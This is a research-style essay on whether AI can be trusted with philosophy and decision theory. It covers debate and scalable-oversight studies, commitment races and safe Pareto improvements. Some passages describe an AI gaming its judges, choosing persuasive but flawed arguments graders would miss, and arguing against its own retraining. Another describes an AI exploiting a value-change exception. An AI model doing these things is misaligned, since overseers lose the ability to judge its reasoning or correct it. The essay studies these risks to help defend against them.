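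Developers could try to make models more independent. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which credits Shulman with many of its ideas, describes a scenario in which groups with different political views each train a truth-seeking AI and notice that the systems tend to converge. This would guard against one group slanting the answers, but would help less with mistakes that all the groups share or that are common in the human writing all their systems learn from.

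Experiments suggest that adding more AI judges may not help much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had groups of three to seven judges read debates on scientific and technological questions with known answers. The accuracy of human groups that used weighted voting rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed a question, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite happened in diverse groups, which supports efforts to build models that reason differently from one another.

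### Comparison with human reasoning

The commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* who proposed checking models of philosophy against one another also wanted to check them against people. Researchers would leave some human philosophical reasoning out when building the models, then see whether the models agreed with it.

This method assumes that the human reasoning is sound and covers the kinds of problem the AI will face. Another commenter's example casts doubt on the first assumption: according to the commenter, philosophers accepted for some 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. A model that anticipated Gettier would have disagreed with almost everyone it was compared with.

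Dai's objection applies to the second assumption, because the models might all fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test. For example, a set of decision theory questions written in 1960, nine years before Nozick's essay, would probably have contained nothing like Newcomb's problem. CDT and EDT agents could both have earned full marks, and the testers would not have known that the two would disagree about a class of cases.

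Dai thought this approach much riskier than first understanding philosophy properly. He also preferred giving excellent philosophers and AI researchers a safe place to think without time pressure, and letting them delegate to other ways of reasoning only when they chose to. They could also overlook a class of problems, but would have time to discover it before anyone relied on their conclusions.

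### Carlsmith's toolkit

Carlsmith recommends using many methods together. He thinks most of the tools for getting good philosophy from AI are the same as those for any research that is hard to evaluate. Each depends on something that could turn out to be false:

| Tool | What it depends on | A case that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the best human philosophers | The examples contain the skill developers want | Experts share a bad habit, and the AI copies it |
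| Grading by the best human philosophers | They can recognise reasoning they could not produce | The argument is too long for anyone to follow |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge | People can judge a hard question by checking easier parts | Each part looks sound, but the whole argument is wrong |
| Studying how models generalise | Behaviour on familiar cases predicts behaviour on new ones | A model reasons well until it meets a new kind of agent |
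| Transparency tools, which reveal a model's internal processing | People can recognise good reasoning as it happens | The model uses concepts that people lack |

The tools are more useful together because they fail in different circumstances. A grader might admire an argument for LDT while a transparency tool shows that the model chose it by predicting which flaws she would miss. She would then have reason to distrust the argument without finding the flaw herself.

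Carlsmith also wants AI to help improve all of these tools. He would first use it for alignment research that people can check by experiment, which should lead to better ways of evaluating research that they can't check that way. This order avoids asking an AI for excellent philosophy before anyone can judge it. But he worries that the AI systems doing the early research may already be able to manipulate people, so people may have to make some of the hardest judgements at the start.

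### Debate with a weaker judge

In debate, one of the main forms of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge should need to settle only the smaller points they still disagree on.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual mathematical assumption that a function *f* gives the answer people truly want, and that *f* is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. For example, people might never find a setting of 1,000 switches that satisfies a long list of rules, but if an AI produces one, they can check it rule by rule. In theory, a debate with enough rounds can extend this kind of checking to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it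 takes.

Newcomb's problem may not meet the assumption, because nobody knows whether it has an answer of this kind. Even if it does, breaking it into smaller questions might not help. Suppose Maya and Tom debate it and soon find that they disagree only about whether to hold the prediction fixed when comparing the two options. The judge still has no rule for settling that disagreement. If Dai is right that any fixed number of rounds may be too few for philosophy, a later argument could always reopen the question.

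The 2026 results come from questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to score the judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, individual people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on subjects that few of them knew well. They chose the right answer 41% of the time before the debate and 58% afterwards. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, did not help. The gain is evidence for debate, although 58% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

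Debate was less reliable when weaker AI models judged it. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance. These results are troubling for the ladder because AI systems in its later stages must judge successors more capable than themselves.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes more precisely when a critic helps. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat the critic's objections as evidence without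 checking them. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Both conditions are harder to meet in philosophy. When a critic supplies an input that makes a computer program fail, the judge can work through what happens. If a critic of EDT supplies Nozick's baseball story, the judge still has to decide whether the man is being irrational. Developers also could not measure whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct decision theories without knowing which theories were correct. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to subjects without checkable answers.

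Debaters could mislead a judge without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the way a debater presents true evidence can influence how the judge interprets it. In Newcomb's problem, one debater could stress that one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars, and the other that every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than the opaque box contained. Both statements are true, so checking them would not protect a judge who gave too much weight to whichever she found more vivid.

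*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems resolve their disagreement together, as people do in mediation, instead of trying to win. This might suit Maya and Tom better, particularly if they are answering slightly different questions without realising it. But the paper accepts that its method is about as vulnerable as debate if a model is fundamentally dishonest. Two honest models could also agree on a mistake, and a judge who could not follow their reasoning would see only that they had agreed.

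Cooper and colleagues think that arguments designed to be hard to evaluate are at least as serious a problem in philosophy as elsewhere. This is partly why they have experts rate the clarity of each critique. Trainers could refuse to reward unclear arguments, but they might then reject a correct argument that nobody has yet managed to express clearly.

### When an AI optimises for its judges

Every method that relies on human graders also faces the objection in Dai's reply to Carlsmith, that the graders' judgements may not be safe once a superhuman AI is optimising to satisfy them. A grader who reliably judges the arguments she normally meets may misjudge those that an AI has selected because she will like them.

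Suppose that only one unsound argument in 1,000 has a flaw that she would never notice. If she read one argument chosen at random, she would be quite safe from this kind of mistake. But an AI that wrote 10,000 unsound arguments would have about ten with such a flaw, and if it could predict her reactions well, it could show her only those. If she took more care and reduced her blind spots to one argument in 100,000, the AI could write a million and again have about ten.

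In simpler settings, AI debaters have already begun to exploit their judges' mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to do this, although the training also improved accuracy in mathematics. Dai described scalable oversight as underwhelming so far, at least in public reports, and thought it faced special difficulties in philosophy. The studies of debate mostly support him, though they also show that debate can help human judges.

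A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* asked why philosophy deserved special attention, and thought researchers would do better to solve the general problem of AI work that looks good but is not. A general solution would help, but it would not be enough for decision theory if it relied on developers later checking a sample of the results, because they have no known correct answers to check them against.

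Carlsmith replies differently, arguing that concepts such as honesty need to withstand only as much optimisation as a particular AI will apply to them, not unlimited optimisation. The same could be true of grades. Developers might use them to reject bad arguments without training the AI to earn the highest grade possible, and they could keep some judges out of the training. These precautions would reduce the pressure on the graders but not remove it, because an AI that learned to exploit one group of people would probably find many of the same weaknesses in another.

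### Whether training for philosophy also trains persuasion

Training an AI to write philosophy that experts rate highly may also teach it to persuade them. This would be dangerous if the AI's conclusions were false, and worse if it had bad aims. For example, an AI trying to avoid retraining could argue for a decision theory under which it should resist its developers' threats. The developers might find the argument convincing and have no independent way to check it.

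Forethought's essay on AI for epistemics suggests comparing how well an AI can persuade people of true claims with how well it can persuade them of anything. It cites a test in which models from around 2024 were significantly better at persuading people of true things. If training in philosophy improved an AI's ability to argue for falsehoods as much as its ability to argue for truths, developers would have a reason to stop the training. But they could run this test only on claims they already knew to be true or false, and an AI might be less constrained by the truth when nobody could check.

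The essay also proposes experiments to find out which kinds of argument lead people to the truth when answers are hard to verify. Researchers could question people before and after they talked with an AI about a related topic, and see whether their answers improved. They could then apply the most successful kinds of argument to philosophy. This approach relies on the same assumption as Shulman's contest, and the essay warns that what works in technical subjects may not work in vaguer or more political ones.

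Philosophers could lower the risk by asking for work that a computer can check, such as a proof that no decision theory satisfies four principles that all seem reasonable. An invalid proof would fail the check no matter how persuasive the AI was. Someone would still have to decide which principle to give up, and causal and evidential decision theorists already disagree about that.

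## Choices that may not wait for an AI's reflection

The plan to delegate decision theory to an AI assumes that the AI can finish thinking before it has to choose. But some choices are irreversible, and in some negotiations the side that stops thinking first gets the better deal. An AI might therefore work out the right theory only after making a decision that lost it most of what the theory could have helped it gain.

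### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before the other does. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have to divide 100 units of energy. Each can either wait and negotiate or rewrite its own code so that it will never accept less than 60. If both wait, they split the energy equally. If only one commits, the other's best option is to take the remaining 40. If both commit, neither can back down, and they fight until nothing is left.

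| | B waits | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A commits to 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes a similar case in which some time passes before either AI can verify what the other has done. Until then, A has to guess. If *p* is the probability that B has already committed, A can expect:

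- Wait: (1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × 40 = 50 − 10*p*
- Commit: (1 − *p*) × 60 + *p* × 0 = 60 − 60*p*

Committing is better for A whenever *p* is below 20%. So if each AI thinks the other is only 10% likely to have committed, both commit and both get nothing. A more destructive fight would make them more cautious, but committing could still be the better choice. If each side also lost 100 units it already owned in a fight, committing would be better whenever *p* was below about 7%.

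A could commit more carefully, by demanding 60 unless it finds that B has also committed to 60. But if B expected this, it would commit to 60 with no exception, because A would then give way. A can foresee this, so it has a reason to drop its own exception.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *The Commitment Races problem* that an agent loses the race if it learns of its rival's commitment before making its own. It can learn this by prediction, so it can lose even to a rival that commits later. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with agents that judge each choice only by its future consequences. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. As a group, they would gain by learning more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows less.

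Even agents that are not greedy can make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of energy, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution, one standard of fairness, maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another standard, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A binds itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units in total, and each thinks it is resisting a bully.

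People seldom end up in fights like this, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might. An AI could bind itself by changing its code, which people cannot do, and it might be able to prove more easily that it had done so. Its victims might also be less able to retaliate. Kokotajlo once resolved to follow an updateless decision theory from then on, and he is now glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

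He is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and other researchers disagree about whether they are. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for being confident of this are weak. An updateless agent can plan for many contingencies, but it still has a reason to make its decisions independent of its rival's, and two agents that both do this may make incompatible demands. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the method might stop a small overlap between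 two demands from turning into a disaster.

### How thinking can weaken a bargainer

Dai gave a related example in his reply to Tyre, in which an agent weakens its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long. Suppose A simulates B's reasoning in detail, all the way to B's final decision. If B realises this, it can safely commit to demanding 60, because A is sure to learn of the commitment before choosing and will then settle for 40. If B had expected A to stop the simulation early, it would have worried that A might commit as well, and it might have preferred to negotiate. A therefore loses 10 units by running the full simulation, and could lose more if B demands more.

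Dai is more worried about subtle mistakes like this than about an AI adopting CDT or Son-of-CDT. With further reflection, A might see exactly where it went wrong, but B's commitment would still stand.

The example also makes it harder to follow Dai's advice that AI should put superhuman amounts of computation into philosophy before anything else. The philosophy of bargaining involves working out what other reasoners would do, and nobody knows how far an AI can take this before the reasoning becomes the kind of simulation Dai warns about. An AI could begin with questions that involve no particular rival, such as what makes a choice rational in Newcomb's problem. But it would already need to understand the danger, or its builders would have to tell it where to stop.

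People have some control over races between AI systems on Earth, since they can refuse to let the systems make binding commitments. They would have much less control over "acausal trade", in which agents too far apart to communicate cooperate or bargain only by predicting each other.

### Concepts that no test can check

An AI with no rival and no deadline could still make an irreversible mistake because of the ideas it started with. *Clarifying "wisdom"* (DiGiovanni, 2025) considers an AI that really tries to do what people want. DiGiovanni leads research on bargaining at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. His essay is about "wisdom concepts", which help define what counts as a catastrophic mistake but which nobody can clearly verify as correct. Some of these concepts come from decision theory, and others from the study of what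 makes beliefs rational.

The essay includes an imagined conversation between two copies of an aligned AI. They are as capable as possible at everything for which they can get objective feedback, and nothing threatens their survival. The first copy asks what they should do about acausal trade. The second proposes doing whatever is best for their values according to the most reasonable decision theory and beliefs, but it cannot say exactly what that means. It suggests asking some copies of themselves to reflect on the question. The first replies that they are those copies, because the humans have already handed them the question.

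They move on to the more specific question of how likely it is that distant superintelligences who love making pointy shapes make decisions in a similar way to them. The first copy thinks about it and answers 0.213. It trusts the principles behind this number because they "work", having led to accurate forecasts and good outcomes in many settings. The second objects that the copies use these same principles to judge what counts as working. The first wants to ask more copies, then realizes that this will not help. Finally, they agree to look up what their developers thought in 2030 and "idealize" those views, but they cannot say what idealizing them would involve.

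DiGiovanni calls the story a caricature. The two copies do no harm while they are stuck, but the danger is that an AI would get unstuck by relying on whatever attitudes it happened to start with. People might have little warning. An AI that had never tried to seize power, and that excelled wherever people could check its answers, might still start with attitudes towards decision theory that we would reject on reflection. It could then pass these attitudes on to its successors.

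Even a deliberate attempt to stay open-minded can fail in this way. In another example from the essay, an AI commits itself to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted. It defines "maximally wise" partly by its current rules for assigning probabilities prior to any evidence. Later, it stops believing that rational agents must reason with such probabilities, but the commitment still binds it to the old rules.

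Dai hoped that an AI could start with a somewhat mistaken way of doing philosophy and gradually correct it. DiGiovanni's examples show how an AI could lose the ability to make those corrections before it knew it needed them. They do not show that people would choose better starting attitudes, since people cannot verify these concepts either. DiGiovanni leaves open how much people should settle in advance and asks what the minimum would be.

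### Whether uncertainty would be enough protection

Christiano expected that an AI unsure of our considered verdict on decision theory would behave sensibly in the meantime. A commitment race is a good test of this claim. An uncertain AI would probably hesitate to commit, as Christiano would hope, because a rival that reasoned the same way might commit too. But the rival could predict this hesitation and commit first.

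Suppose B has committed to demanding *d* of the 100 units, and A has to accept or refuse. As in the ultimatum game, CDT counts refusing as worth nothing, while LDT counts it as worth 50, because B would have settled for that if it had predicted a refusal. Let *q* be A's confidence that we would endorse LDT on reflection, with CDT as the only alternative. If A averages across the two theories, its expected ratings are:

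- Accept: 100 − *d*
- Refuse: *q* × 50 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 50*q*

If *q* is 50%, A refuses any demand that would leave it with less than 25 units. B can work this out, so it demands 75. An AI certain of CDT would have accepted a share of almost nothing, and one certain of LDT would have refused anything less than 50.

Christiano's claim is partly right, because A's uncertainty protects it from the most extreme demands. But A still gets only half of what it could have had if it had been certain of LDT, and it cannot recover the difference by becoming certain later. The protection also depends on A averaging across the theories. If A followed whichever theory it thought more probable, it would settle for almost nothing when *q* was 49%. And if B had committed to 80 without predicting A's response, A's refusal would start a real fight.

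### Safeguards until the theory is settled

Builders could limit early AI systems to tasks on which the rival theories agree, such as proving theorems, and forbid them to make binding commitments. Yudkowsky recommended a limited first AI, which would have been such a system. Limiting early systems this way seems the best place to start, because it keeps them from binding themselves too early without requiring anyone to settle which theory is right. But companies want agents that can negotiate. Ordinary work can also create prisoner's dilemmas if a company assigns it to thousands of copies of the same model. And limiting one system doesn't stop rival systems from making binding commitments.

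A "decision-theoretically corrigible" AI, which avoids acting on contested theories and helps people decide between them, would have more freedom. This works well if the AI can wait. But if B has already demanded 75 units, A should accept under CDT but perhaps refuse under LDT. Neither action is neutral, and asking for more time may amount to refusing.

The AI could ask people what to do, but it might not be able to reach anyone. DiGiovanni's example involves a "surrogate goal", which an AI gives its successor to protect what the AI cares about. The successor cares slightly more about the surrogate, so anyone making threats will target that instead. If developers had forbidden their AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then killed everyone, the surviving AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate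 goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI with bad aims might try to use it to justify other changes.

*Tentatively against making AIs "wise"*, an entry in the competition about automating wisdom and philosophy, recommends that early AIs reason in steps people can check, rather than offer wise intuitions they can't justify, and that people continue to make the overall moral judgements. Clear reasoning would help people who had to advise an AI during a negotiation, but they would still need time to consider it and some understanding of the theories involved.

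Another approach is to keep important choices reversible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists measures such as delaying decisions about how to govern space and making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. But in a race, a commitment works only because the agent cannot reverse it, so an AI that keeps all its options open is likely to give way. Reversibility would work better as a rule for both sides. If both sides' commitments became binding only after a delay, A and B could discover that their demands were incompatible in time to withdraw them, though they might still compete over which of them withdrew.

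Builders could also settle a few starting attitudes in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, even if two AIs disagreed about what division was fair, they could agree to abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if their negotiations failed.

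In the energy example, A and B could agree that if both committed to 60, each would get 40 instead of fighting. Each would then do as well as if it had given in to the other's demand. But an agreement like this can encourage larger demands. Committing would now be worth

(1 − *p*) × 60 + *p* × 40 = 60 − 20*p*,

which is better than waiting (50 − 10*p*) unless B is certain to commit. Both would therefore commit, and each would get 40. This is much better than a war but worse than the 50 they would have got by waiting.

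DiGiovanni recognises this danger. The improvement is safe only if the agreement doesn't change what the agents demand, and each may want assurance of this before agreeing. Researchers have not settled exactly what assurance is necessary. DiGiovanni mainly wants developers to avoid accidentally ruling out such agreements, and does not ask them to build any particular one into their AIs now.

A pause in AI development, which Dai favours, would give people more time to study these questions. If every developer took part, it would also prevent rival AIs from making commitments, which no safeguard inside a single system can do. But the same choices would return when the pause ended, so its value for decision theory would depend on how much people had learned by then.

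### What human decision theorists could still do

People need to understand some decision theory to design safeguards like these, even if they leave the theory itself to an AI. For example, they can look for mistakes that developers should test for. A developer who had never heard of commitment races would be unlikely to test whether a model enters them recklessly.

*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for tests of this kind. The tests would look for models that endorse commitments ruling out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), make high-stakes decisions without first seeking relevant information when they have time, or are overconfident about questions on which experts disagree. Researchers can recognise many of these failures without knowing which decision theory is correct, just as Maya and Tom could both see that Lena was reasoning badly.

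The Center on Long-Term Risk published a brief report on its first tests in 2026. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining problems, and he is unsure how much the results will reveal about future systems. He also warns that trying to correct the failures could have harmful side effects.

Decision theorists could also supply examples of good reasoning. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. He suggests that AI companies add good explanations of the topic to their training data. This would take little effort, but it would help only where researchers already had sound ideas to explain.

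*Clarifying "wisdom"* gives a small example of how an explanation might help. Alice is afraid of conflict with Bob in the ultimatum game, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. If $10 is at stake, Bob can offer her just over $2 and keep nearly $8. Alice had not thought of Yudkowsky's proposed policy of refusing unfair offers just often enough that the other player gains nothing by making them. If she accepted a $2 offer slightly less than 62.5% of the time, Bob could expect slightly less than 0.625 × $8 = $5 from making it, so he would do better to offer her $5.

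Alice would have preferred this policy, but she needed to know about it before committing herself. It also would not have protected her completely. If Bob had committed to a $2 offer because he expected her to accept it, her refusals would cost them both money.

The third use of human research is to choose where an AI's reflection starts. Researchers can help with this without identifying the correct decision theory. For example, they might find that a particular rule would permanently bind an AI to its first ideas about probability, or stop it from making a valuable agreement later. They could then advise developers to leave that rule out.

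A reader of DiGiovanni's agenda asked why powerful AIs would not work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but he wants people to study the subject now in case the AIs, or the people overseeing them, rule out the best options before then. He also plans to hand some of the research to AI assistants as they improve. The Center on Long-Term Risk says a severe shortage of researchers is slowing the work.

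DiGiovanni would leave these assistants to work out how an AI's attitudes towards decision theory affect its willingness to make safe Pareto improvements, because he considers the question less urgent or harder for people to make progress on. But he also says that such attitudes do not correct themselves, so the assistants' own attitudes could influence their answers. People would be wise to do at least some of this work before they hand it to an AI.
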